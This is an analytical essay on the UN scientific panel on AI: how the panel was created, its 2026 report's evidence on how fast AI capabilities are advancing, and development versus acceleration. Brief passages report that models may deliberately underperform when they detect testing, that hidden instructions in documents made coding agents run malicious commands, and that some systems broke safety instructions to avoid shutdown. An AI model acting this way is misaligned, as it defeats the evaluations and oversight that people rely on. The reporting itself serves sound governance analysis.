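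Governments instead created a UN panel led by scientists, which Pouget and colleagues had advised against. The researchers feared that such a panel would dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The closest precedent in their paper is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments can comment on but do not approve. The researchers thought this worked because radiation science is fairly stable. AI is not stable, but the Panel benefits from the same arrangement because no government can veto what it writes about the speed of AI progress.

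Part of their plan has happened anyway, since the International AI Safety Report continues separately and the Panel can draw on it. At the June meeting, Britain asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating the report.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford response to the zero draft, came closest to proposing permanent monitoring of capabilities. It suggested four permanent working groups, on capabilities and risks, impacts, access, and the Sustainable Development Goals. The first could have proposed thresholds for judging when a capability or risk had become serious. Each group would have published a report and an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent subjects. The groups could have released drafts as soon as they had approved them, without waiting for the annual report.

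The plan by Morse and colleagues would also have given governments more control. A council of 40 member states would have approved the experts and the annual report, and could have changed the report's wording by a two-thirds majority. Any state on the council could have added a footnote recording its dissent. Morse and colleagues thought the political support would justify this, and a two-thirds vote is faster to reach than unanimity. But on a contested subject like the pace of AI, the council could have softened findings that the working groups had published quickly.

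The designs differed most over industry's role. Morse and colleagues wanted the lead experts to have no direct ties to companies or governments. Their design allowed up to three specialists with industry ties in each working group and included separate advisory councils for companies and civil society. CCIA called industry seats on the Panel "essential", and ICC argued that many breakthroughs come from the private sector. Both positions have merit, because the people who know most about unreleased models work for the developers, who also have the most to gain from how the Panel describes those models.

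Governments compromised by letting people from industry join the Panel but requiring candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the second revision had only encouraged. They also allowed no more than two members to share an employer or other affiliation. Civil society contributed to the talks too. Access Now (2025), a group that defends the digital rights of people and communities at risk, sent its submission eight days before the Elements Paper came out. But the final text provides no advisory council for companies or campaigners.

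After the resolution was adopted, Fournier-Tombs recommended that the Panel assess risks in a way it could repeat every year, so that governments could compare the results. The same advice applies to capabilities, because if the Panel changed its measure between 2026 and 2027, readers could not tell whether an apparent acceleration came from AI progress or from the new measure. The resolution does not require the Panel to use the same measures each year.

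### Forty members and a vote

The Secretary-General then had to find 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). This process replaced a more political one in the first revision, under which a 20-member committee, half of it nominated and elected by member states, would have appointed the Panel.

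Governments had adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States did not request one, although it forced a vote the same morning on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. In February 2026, it requested a vote on the Secretary-General's list of proposed panel members. The General Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote.

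The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try "to regulate or stifle" important technologies. The Panel cannot regulate, so this objection applies more to the Dialogue and what might follow from it. Ukraine supported the Panel but had reservations about the expert Russia nominated, citing reported links to a large state-owned bank.

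The American vote did not stop the appointments, and the Panel has American members, including the computational linguist Martha Palmer. But the vote could still make the Panel's work harder, because the Panel cannot demand data and relies on developers to share it voluntarily. Many of the leading frontier developers are American, and they might be more willing to share unpublished test results with a body that their own government supported.

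### Assessing capabilities without the word

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence took up the subject even though the word is missing from its mandate. The opening pages of its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describe its work as an assessment of "the capabilities and the emerging opportunities and risks" of AI. The first of the Panel's seven working groups covers advances in AI science, and Bengio told the General Assembly that this group's subject includes trajectories that could help policymakers anticipate where the technology is going. This is close to the horizon scanning in the Elements Paper.

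The UN transcript of that meeting records no delegation objecting to the working group. India asked for "strict adherence to the agreed mandate", but its concern was that the Panel might concentrate on risks and neglect opportunities. China welcomed the seven groups and mentioned the one on cutting-edge science. Uganda called the Panel a "critical global early warning system", and Indonesia referred to its "early warning nature", although governments had left the phrase "early warning" out of every draft.

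The resolution's mandate to assess risks and impacts can easily be read to include a good deal of work on capabilities, because nobody can judge the risk that AI will help criminals break into computers without knowing how good it is at breaking into computers. But the resolution doesn't require the Panel to examine how fast AI is advancing. The current members chose to do so, and their successors could choose to spend the time on something else.

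## What the UN Scientific Panel reported about speed in 2026

The Scientific Panel published its preliminary report four months after its first meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch on 1 July 2026 that the members had written it in about a month and a half. They used published benchmark scores, two trend charts from Epoch AI and several findings about AI agents to judge how fast frontier AI was improving, and ran no tests of their own.

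### Three tests

The United Nations report begins its evidence with three benchmarks on which the best models had improved a great deal.

| Test | Subject | Earlier best score | Later best score | Source the Panel gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | 8% | 45%, 16 months later | Scale AI's leaderboard |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 36% in 2023 | About 95% in 2026 | Epoch AI |
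| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 | Epoch AI |

Each GPQA Diamond question has four possible answers, so guessing alone would earn about 25%. If models guess whenever they don't know the answer, the best model in 2023 knew about 15% of the answers and the best in 2026 knew about 93%, a larger increase than in the raw scores.

The scores show rapid progress, but they do not show acceleration. A starting score and a final score give only an average speed. The Panel also plotted the scores in between, but percentages are a poor measure of acceleration because they flatten out as they approach 100%. GPQA Diamond scores are already so close to 100% that even a much better model could gain only a few points.

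Each test also has its own limits. Humanity's Last Exam was written specifically to be hard for AI, which partly explains the low starting score. The FrontierMath result leaves out the fourth and hardest tier of problems. The Panel also lists general reasons to distrust test scores, but does not apply them to these three tests. A model may have memorised published answers during training, which would make its score too high. It may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which is mainly a worry for tests of dangerous abilities.

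The Panel says little about how earlier forecasts turned out, but it notes that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted". This suggests that experts may have been too cautious in their forecasts, at least about mathematics.

### The charts behind "accelerating"

The Panel's main evidence of acceleration is a pair of charts adapted from Epoch AI. In the first, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year after that. In the second, METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate, doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that.

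For the index, Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend and chose the one that left the smallest errors. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom, so Epoch AI applied two standard penalties for the extra complexity. The bent line still did better. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, the bent line won about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the penalty. (Epoch AI now gives the two rates as 8.3 and 15.5 points, apparently because it has since improved how it fits the lines.)

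An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the later rate is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. The Panel reported "nearly twice as fast" without this interval, so its readers cannot tell that the data fit both a modest speed-up and a tripling.

The time horizon suggests a smaller speed-up than the index does, 43% compared with about 89%. The time horizon's doubling time fell from 6.6 to 4.6 months, a speed-up that the Panel's caption describes as "almost 50%" and Epoch AI's text as 40%. The index's interval includes both 43% and 89%, so the two measures do not contradict each other.

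The date of the bend is also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for the index runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models could still have caused the speed-up, because the fitted line probably bends too early. In a separate analysis from April 2026, which the Panel also cites, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores as well as a trend two to three times faster. A continuous line can't jump, so the best fit starts rising more steeply before the jump happens.

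Both lines in the charts bend upwards in 2024 and are straight afterwards, which means that progress continued at a faster but constant rate. The charts do not show that progress was still speeding up in 2026, so "accelerated in 2024" would be a better description than "accelerating". Progress may have kept accelerating, however, because several curves that continue to bend upwards predicted the data about as well in the April analysis. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

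The same analysis suggests the speed-up may not be general. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration there, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. This evidence fits the Panel's phrase "in some areas accelerating" well.

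The data in the charts were six months old when the Panel published them. The longest time horizon shown is just under five hours. According to Globaia, a website that summarises METR's findings, METR's estimate had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, though METR treats estimates above 16 hours as less reliable.

### What a doubling time means over a year

The Panel writes in its summary that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling "every four to seven months", a range it attributes to one study. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

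Four to seven months may seem a fairly narrow range, but the difference compounds. If the doubling time is $d$ months, task length grows over $m$ months by a factor of:

$$2^{m/d}$$

Over a 12-month reporting cycle, a doubling time of seven months gives growth by a factor of $2^{12/7}$, or about 3.3, and one of four months gives a factor of $2^{3}$, or 8. The table applies these factors to an agent that can now complete tasks that take a person eight hours.

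| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Task length after one year | Task length after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 26 hours | 86 hours |
| 6.6 months | 3.5 times | 28 hours | 99 hours |
| 4.6 months | 6.1 times | 49 hours | 298 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 hours | 512 hours |

After two years, the agent could complete tasks about two working weeks long at the slowest rate of progress and about thirteen working weeks long at the fastest. Both outcomes fall within the Panel's range, but a government planning for one could be badly unprepared for the other.

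The true rate may also lie outside that range. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses only models released in 2025 and calculates a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would multiply task length by more than ten in a year. The post warns that this could result from METR's choice of tasks, which cover only coding, and its chart includes a possible return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. An estimate from a shorter period is more current but relies on fewer models, so a single unusual release can change it.

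The Panel adds that if the trend continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, but it doesn't define "soon". Agents that can do eight-hour tasks would progress to 40-hour tasks, a full working week, in about nine months at the fastest rate in the Panel's range and sixteen months at the slowest. If METR's 17-hour estimate was roughly right, agents could already complete some two-working-day tasks at least half the time when the report came out.

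### What the Panel reported about agents

The most concrete evidence that AI had become more capable outside tests comes from cybersecurity. The United Nations report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the flawed FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic limited access to the model because attackers could also use it to find flaws.

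Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. After it began using such models, it fixed 423 in April 2026. The Panel calls this a 1,000% rise, but by its own figures the rise was at least 1,300%. Mozilla probably also searched harder for bugs, so the count does not measure the models' ability alone. On CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known flaws in real software, the best result rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

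These examples depend heavily on reports by Anthropic and Mozilla, which took part in the work. They are still useful because finding a real flaw in widely used software is hard to dismiss as recalling a memorised test answer. But they do not establish a rate of improvement, and other kinds of work may not have advanced as quickly.

The evidence on science is weaker than the Panel's summary suggests. In the summary, the Panel says AI agents in automated chemistry laboratories increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. In the body of the report, it describes a tenfold increase in data throughput, but a laboratory can collect ten times as much data without discovering useful materials ten times as fast.

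The Panel also lists what AI still did poorly, including complex projects with many steps, physical work, factual accuracy and many of the world's languages. Agents were also vulnerable to hidden instructions. In one study, attackers who placed such instructions in documents or code that agents read got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Even an agent that can complete a week of work may therefore be too risky to leave unsupervised for that long.

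The Panel writes that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. It reports that no scientific method can guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that some systems in laboratory tests broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

### Do the descriptions of the pace agree?

The United Nations report describes the pace of progress differently in different places.

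| Part of the report | Wording | Evidence the Panel cites there |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "rapid, and in some areas accelerating, progress" | None at that point |
| Introduction | "Empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities" | METR's time-horizon research |
| Findings on AI science | "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating" | Epoch AI's April analysis and METR's website |
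| Possible trajectories | "Steady progress is hampered" by shortages of energy and data | A foresight project by the AI Alliance Network |

The strongest claim is in the introduction, and it has the least support. The Panel cites a 2026 version of METR's paper, but the abstract of the 2025 version says only that the trend "may have accelerated". The phrase "potentially accelerating" is closer to the evidence, though it may be slightly too cautious for programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found strong evidence of a past speed-up.

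The claim about shortages is harder to fit with the others. It comes from a 2025 project on what AI might look like in ten years, which involved more than 270 researchers and was based on 21 foresight sessions and 32 interviews. Experts may be right that energy and data are scarce even if test scores have not yet started rising more slowly, because developers can spend more or find ways around a shortage. The Panel reports that developers are using synthetic data as high-quality human-labelled data become scarce, and that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is projected to rise from about $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026.

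The statements can all be true if shortages have slowed progress without making it slow. The Panel doesn't explain this or estimate when a shortage might begin to show in the measurements. Someone who read only the introduction would expect acceleration, even though the trajectories alone might suggest a slowdown.

The haste may explain some of the inconsistency. According to the UN Transcripts record of the General Assembly session on 19 June, seven working groups drafted material on different subjects, and a smaller editorial group handled urgent decisions. With more time, the editors could have made the groups' wording consistent.

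### AI that works on AI

The Panel presents three pieces of evidence that AI was contributing to AI research.

RE-Bench is a set of AI research engineering problems. The Panel reports that agents outperformed human researchers on tasks taking up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour ones. In the original experiment, people and agents worked on the same problems under different time limits, so the result shows that people made better use of extra time. The result was also more than a year old by the time of the Panel's report, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* had used RE-Bench in March 2025. The Panel acknowledges this and calls the result a floor for current performance, which is reasonable given how much models had improved since.

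MLE-Bench tests agents on problems from data science competitions. The Panel writes that results have steadily improved but gives no scores, so readers cannot judge how fast they improved. Competition problems have a clear goal and an automatic score, while a researcher often has to decide which problem is worth working on.

The Panel's best-known figure is that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". Its only source is an April 2026 post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about the company's progress in cloud computing, so the figure seems to describe Google rather than AI developers in general.

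Even within one company, the share of code written by AI is weak evidence of how fast research is moving. Suppose programmers keep writing 100 lines a day while AI adds 300 more, so that AI writes 75% of the code. The extra 300 lines might let the company run many more experiments, or they might be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. To tell the difference, the Panel would have needed evidence on how quickly researchers got results with and without AI.

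The Panel writes that this use of AI "creates a feedback loop" and that "some forecasters" expect the loop to speed up progress, but it doesn't name them or cite a forecast. It treats the loop as real and its effect as a matter of opinion. The distinction is defensible, since AI was clearly helping to build AI by 2026, but the Panel doesn't give the size of the effect. A 5% speedup in research would be hard to notice, while a doubling would matter a great deal to the governments reading the report.

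### A few organisations supplied most of the numbers

Epoch AI supplied the capabilities index, both trend charts, the analysis of acceleration and two of the three main benchmark results. METR measured the time horizons, and its researchers created RE-Bench. The other figures came largely from companies with a commercial interest in AI, including Google and Scale AI, which sells training data to developers. OpenAI researchers built MLE-Bench.

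Some of the evidence also overlaps. FrontierMath is one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, so a big gain on it helps raise the index. METR used RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon research. A reader may think several independent measurements agree when some share the same tests. An error by Epoch AI or METR could also affect several of the Panel's findings at once.

The Panel had few alternatives, because these measurements require money, technical staff and access to the models, and hardly anyone outside the industry has all three. Epoch AI and METR publish much of their data and correct their mistakes openly, so they are better sources than a company's announcement. But the Panel could have told readers how few groups its conclusions depended on and included the uncertainty those groups had already calculated.

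The same concern applies to the Panel's use of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio also chairs. Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had relied on that report's synthesis of the evidence, so agreement between the two reports about capabilities is only weak evidence that separate groups of scientists reached the same conclusion.

### Short, medium and long term

The Panel's outlook takes up less than a page of the United Nations report. In the short term, the Panel expects larger models, widespread use of reasoning models and early agents that handle real tasks. In the medium term, it expects networks of agents working together, AI combined with robotics, and "world models", which simulate what might happen next. In the long term, it expects agents that organise and improve themselves, along with "exponential acceleration of the technology".

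None of these periods has a date. Much of the short-term list was already true in 2026. "Long term" could mean five years or fifty, and the difference matters most for self-improving agents, because it determines how long governments would have to prepare.

The Panel's order of events is also optimistic. It places mature tools for understanding AI's inner workings and "established governance frameworks" in the medium term, before self-improving agents, but gives no reason to expect this order. Elsewhere, it reports that AI already contributes to AI research and that governance is falling behind, which suggests that self-improving agents could easily come first.

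The Panel also gives no probabilities and describes only one path. Unlike the OECD's scenarios, its list doesn't include the possibility that progress stalls, although the shortages it mentions could lead to a stall.

The rate of progress is also missing from the Panel's list of evidence gaps. That list covers:

- productivity
- jobs
- chemical and biological misuse
- the environment
- supply chains
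- governance tools
- the effects of AI on people and societies

The Panel describes these as examples, so the omission does not mean its members considered the question settled. Still, Epoch AI had written only weeks earlier that it could not determine a precise growth rate and wanted more tests outside programming and mathematics. A scientific panel could have asked governments to fund research to fill this gap. The planned thematic briefs also omit the question.

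### How forty people agreed

Bengio explained the consensus rule to the General Assembly in the session recorded by UN Transcripts. After drafting, each member reviewed the whole report and could approve or refuse it. No member refused. A refusal would have been recorded at the end of the report but would not have blocked publication. Members could also challenge particular wording or register that they could not support it, and Ressa said such dissent "stays visible".

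Panel members could see where they disagreed with one another, but the published report does not identify the points in dispute. Its disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Bengio said that reaching consensus sometimes meant writing about things on which a sufficient majority agreed. Readers therefore cannot tell how many members doubted that AI was accelerating, or whether anyone wanted a date for self-improving agents.

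The rule prevents a single member from blocking an unwelcome finding, which is especially valuable because members come from rival countries and some work in the industry. But it can also make it harder for the Panel to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, which the Panel has said is its job. The pace of AI is among the subjects on which experts disagree most, and a short account of the competing views would have been more informative than the phrase "some forecasters".

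Ressa described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people who have to agree tend to leave out the most alarming claims. This is plausible, but the need to agree can also remove sceptical claims. A member who thought benchmark gains greatly exaggerated real progress would have had to persuade the others too. Consensus probably moved the report towards the middle of the members' views, so it is not quite the floor Ressa described.

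### What the co-chairs added

The co-chairs made stronger claims about acceleration than most of the report does. At the launch, Ressa said of the pace, "It is accelerating." Her example, the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam, shows rapid progress but not acceleration. Bengio spoke of "very rapid and accelerating progress of AI capabilities across domains", according to the United Nations transcript. The report's summary limits this claim to "some areas", but its introduction describes capabilities as accelerating without that limit.

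Bengio was also more open about uncertainty. He told reporters that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau. He saw no evidence of one, but said that companies' progress could stall the following month. Others think there is a good chance that rapid progress will continue. He told the General Assembly that the world's blind spot was its failure to take these possibilities seriously, and he wanted governments to prepare for all of them.

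He said that the report "really hammers" this uncertainty, but the report covers it only in a single list of trajectories. Readers would have learned more from a page based on his answers to journalists. He explained, for example, that a plateau would let other countries catch up with the leaders, while continued exponential progress would probably widen the gap.

A footnote in the United Nations report describes a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. Most of their disagreement about AI's effects remained even when they considered the same scenario for AI progress, because they differed over how labour markets would absorb the technology. Bengio, by contrast, said that economists typically reach different conclusions because they imagine different futures for AI's capabilities. Given the survey's findings, better forecasts of capabilities would settle less of the economic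 argument than he suggested.

Bengio gave his fullest account of the research feedback loop when answering questions. When Russia's delegate raised self-improving AI at the General Assembly, Bengio replied that the report discussed it "very briefly" and that it "deserves more". He said that the leading companies plainly intend to build AI that designs its own successors. At the launch, he said that once AI matched the best human researchers in the field, a company could run a great many copies of it to design a better version, which would then design the next one.

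He called this one plausible scenario and said he was agnostic about whether it would happen. He also said some people in AI companies thought it might be as close as 18 months to two years away, which would be between January and July 2028, counting from the launch. Those companies benefit when investors believe a breakthrough is near. Neither co-chair gave any other timetable.

The United Nations (2026) expects the Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. If AI began to design its own successors on the earliest of those dates, this would be the only full annual report governments received beforehand.

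## How the assessments weighed development against acceleration

Few governments have enough money or technical staff both to prepare for much more powerful AI and to help their people benefit from existing AI. The UN and OECD bodies considered both important but did not give them equal weight, and neither did the governments that met in Geneva in July 2026.

### The case for putting development first

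Most countries have little say in how AI develops. In the United Nations report, the Scientific Panel repeats the finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

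The Panel describes the AI divide as a gap in influence as well as access. A health ministry that rents a foreign model can use it, but may be unable to inspect it, adapt it to local languages or keep using it if the supplier withdraws.

Access alone also brings few benefits. In India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. It saved patients' sight because clinics could already treat them. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice sessions than students without AI, and those with an AI tutor that gave hints did 127% better. In a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those without AI, but the tutor reduced this effect.

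Some harms from AI already fall on people with little protection, and governments would have to deal with them even if AI never improved again. In Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Models also give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.

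Most of the evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. The Panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and almost no effect on jobs or wages in Denmark. Neither result is much evidence about street traders or farm workers. The Panel warns that policy built on such studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The lack of evidence from those places also weakens the development case a little, because nobody knows how much investment in skills or data would achieve there.

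### From better models to economic growth

The Panel divides the path from technology to economic results into five stages. In the technology stage, for example, a model becomes good enough to do a shop's bookkeeping. Access depends on whether the shop has an internet connection and can afford the service. Adoption means the owner digitises the records, learns to check the results and changes how the shop orders stock. Diffusion follows as other businesses do the same. National figures for productivity and wages change only in the final stage.

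A delay at any stage limits the benefit of a better model. Suppose AI could save 20% of the time spent on half of a country's office work, but only 10% of offices use it. The country then saves 1% of its office time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1). A model that saves twice as much time would raise this to 2%, while spreading the old model to 40% of offices would raise it to 4%.

Electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign their factories around electric motors. Economists call this a productivity J-curve. Firms pay for training, data and reorganisation before they see the gains, so measured productivity can stay flat or dip at first.

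Economic forecasts therefore differ much more than descriptions of the technology do:

| Type of forecast the Panel cites | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Cautious | AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years |
| Intermediate | Economic output is 5% to 7% higher after ten years |
| Full automation | Output rises about tenfold, while wages fall sharply |

The Panel writes that the forecasts "span an order of magnitude". That fits the first two rows, but a tenfold rise is a gain of 900%, more than a hundred times the intermediate forecast. In that scenario, workers' share of income falls from about 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks, so even growth that large could leave most people worse off.

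The Panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters that gives a better sense of how much difference faster AI progress might make. The median economist expected American productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year to 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. (The Panel's main text calls the 1.2% AI's own contribution, but a footnote gives it as total productivity growth, which is easier to reconcile with the cautious forecast.) Over five years, productivity would grow by about 6% in the first case and 10% in the second, a worthwhile but hardly transformative difference.

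The five stages are a limited guide to the future. Better AI may speed up adoption, for instance if agents can digitise a shop's records themselves. Harm can also skip most of the stages, because a criminal needs only access to a capable model to attack a hospital, even in a country where hardly anyone uses AI. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect economic growth to take time, but misuse may come sooner.

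### The case for worrying about acceleration

Chatbots for companionship and mental health are an example of the evidence dilemma. According to the Panel, at least 24% of American adults have used them for therapy or company, well before researchers had established whether they were safe. Families have since gone to court over deaths. Maria Ressa, who had warned about social media for years before governments acted, asked delegates in Geneva not to "wait for certainty that will not arrive in time to matter", according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day.

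A simple calculation shows why speed matters to this choice. Suppose a safeguard costs $c$ and would prevent damage of $L$, and that the danger is real with probability $p$. If a government waits for proof, there is a probability $q$ that a real danger causes the damage before the proof arrives. If the proof comes first, the government buys the safeguard then. The average cost of waiting is:

$$p\,[\,qL + (1-q)\,c\,]$$

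In the earlier example of a $1 billion safeguard against $20 billion of damage, if there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, acting now costs $1 billion. Waiting costs an average of $0.48 billion if $q$ is 20% and $1.62 billion if $q$ is 80%. Acting and waiting cost the same when $q$ is about 47%. Faster progress in AI raises $q$ unless researchers also produce evidence faster, so the same government could be right to wait in a slow-moving field but not in a fast one.

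The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and most of its suggestions would produce evidence sooner. They include tests that stay useful longer as developers improve their models, monitoring after release, and shared databases of incidents. Monitoring and incident reports seem especially useful because they also reveal problems nobody thought to test for.

The calculation is weak because nobody knows $p$ or $L$, so anyone who assumes large enough damage can justify almost any precaution. The value of $c$ can also include benefits that poorer countries lose, such as when a diagnostic tool arrives two years late. The dilemma is therefore a strong argument for precautions that have a small $c$ and that governments can reverse, but a much weaker one for permanent restrictions with a large $c$.

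A government can repeal a rule that proves too strict, but it cannot undo some of the harm that AI could cause, such as a pandemic. The Panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, although it says the extent of that risk remains poorly understood. Nor can anyone recall a model after its developer has published it for download.

Safeguards also lag behind the technology. Leading developers have started to restrict models that pass certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outside body verifies them. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instruments, from laws to voluntary codes. These operate mostly at company level, and their effectiveness is rarely measured.

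### How each body combined the two

The order of topics and the planned follow-up work roughly indicate what each body cared about most. The Panel's chapter of main findings has eight headings. Two are mainly about acceleration, covering the gap between capabilities and governance and the rise of agents. Three are mainly about development, covering unequal inputs and results, the AI divide, and the conditions that make AI useful. One, on how few companies and countries have trained frontier models, concerns both. The other two cover disinformation and human rights.

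| | Advisory Body | OECD | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of topics | Opportunities, then risks | Benefits, then risks (2024) | Capabilities outpacing governance, then concentration and the AI divide |
| Main place for acceleration | A reason to consider a stronger agency later | Competitive races (2024), one of four scenarios (2026) | Two of eight main findings |
| Main place for development | Inclusion of neglected countries, and funding | Poverty and inequality, among the benefits and risks (2024) | Three of eight main findings |
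| Follow-up work | Quarterly digests on the Sustainable Development Goals, yearly reports on capabilities | Updated ratings of AI's abilities | Briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, among others |
| What the recommendations would pay for | A capacity network, a global fund, a scientific panel and a small office | Safety research and preparing workers, among others (2024) | Nothing, since the Panel makes no recommendations |

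The Advisory Body put the most weight on development, the OECD's 2026 scenarios put the most on acceleration, and the Panel fell between the two. Two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, the capacity network and the global fund, would directly help countries that lack skills and computing power. That fits its Opportunity Scan, in which experts blamed slow benefits mainly on infrastructure. The OECD scenarios describe what the best AI could do but give little idea of who could use it.

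The Panel's planned briefs cover neither the pace of AI progress nor the AI divide, although developing countries had made the divide their main request.

It is easy to read too much into these signs. Development has four headings and acceleration two if the heading on concentration counts as development, but each has three if it counts as acceleration. The Panel's chapter on findings by domain has seven parts because the Panel had seven working groups, not because the seven subjects mattered equally. Reports usually describe a technology before its effects, so putting capabilities first may mean little.

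### Where the aims conflict

The sharpest conflict is over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who can download them can run and modify the model. This suits countries that worry about dependence, because they can keep sensitive data within their borders, the developer cannot cut off access, and local programmers can adapt the model to their own crops or clinics. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. In the United Nations report, the Panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

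Most people on both sides could probably accept open weights for models too weak to do serious damage. They disagree about models near the frontier, and faster progress means open models become dangerous sooner. Open models may already be dangerous for some purposes. The Panel cites evidence that people can train even small open models to be as persuasive as frontier ones, so restricting only the largest models would do little against propaganda.

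Closed models carry a political risk, as countries learned in 2026. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise a private discussion among policy specialists for the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. Participants said that many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, wanted reassurance about access to American models after Washington held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the resulting choice for many countries as between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models.

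Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos show that even a sensible restriction can have unequal effects. A bank in Nairobi without access cannot use the model to check its own systems. It still benefits when other organisations fix flaws in widely used software such as Firefox, but it gets no help with software that only it uses.

Expert time is scarce too. The Panel reports that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. A small country with three such people may have to choose between testing a tool for rural clinics and following research on loss of control. The Panel faces a similar choice each time it decides on a brief.

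The aims also conflict over how soon to limit AI development. Countries just starting to build an AI industry may see limits as a way for those already ahead to keep their advantage. But limits on frontier training would initially apply to only a handful of companies, so they would do little direct harm to most countries. The indirect harm could be larger if limits delayed useful models or made them more expensive.

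### Where the aims support each other

Independent testing serves both development and safety. A laboratory in Ethiopia that checks whether a medical chatbot makes sense in Tigrinya can also check whether its safeguards work in that language. This matters outside Ethiopia because if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Tigrinya, anyone with a translation program can get the answer. The Panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes as one way to build these testing skills. Testing frontier models is probably the best way for poorer countries that cannot afford to train them to gain some influence.

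People worried about development and those worried about acceleration both dislike the concentration of computing power. The first group objects to high prices and dependence, the second to a few companies making decisions that affect everyone. Their remedies are less compatible. The Panel suggests that countries might pool money, data and computing power, and Chatham House lists early efforts in Europe, Brazil and Africa. Pooling would give more countries a say, but it would also let more organisations build powerful models, and dozens of developers are harder to monitor than a few. Sharing computing power for local applications and testing would avoid most of this problem.

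### What governments said in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations beforehand, while most other groups ranked safety first.

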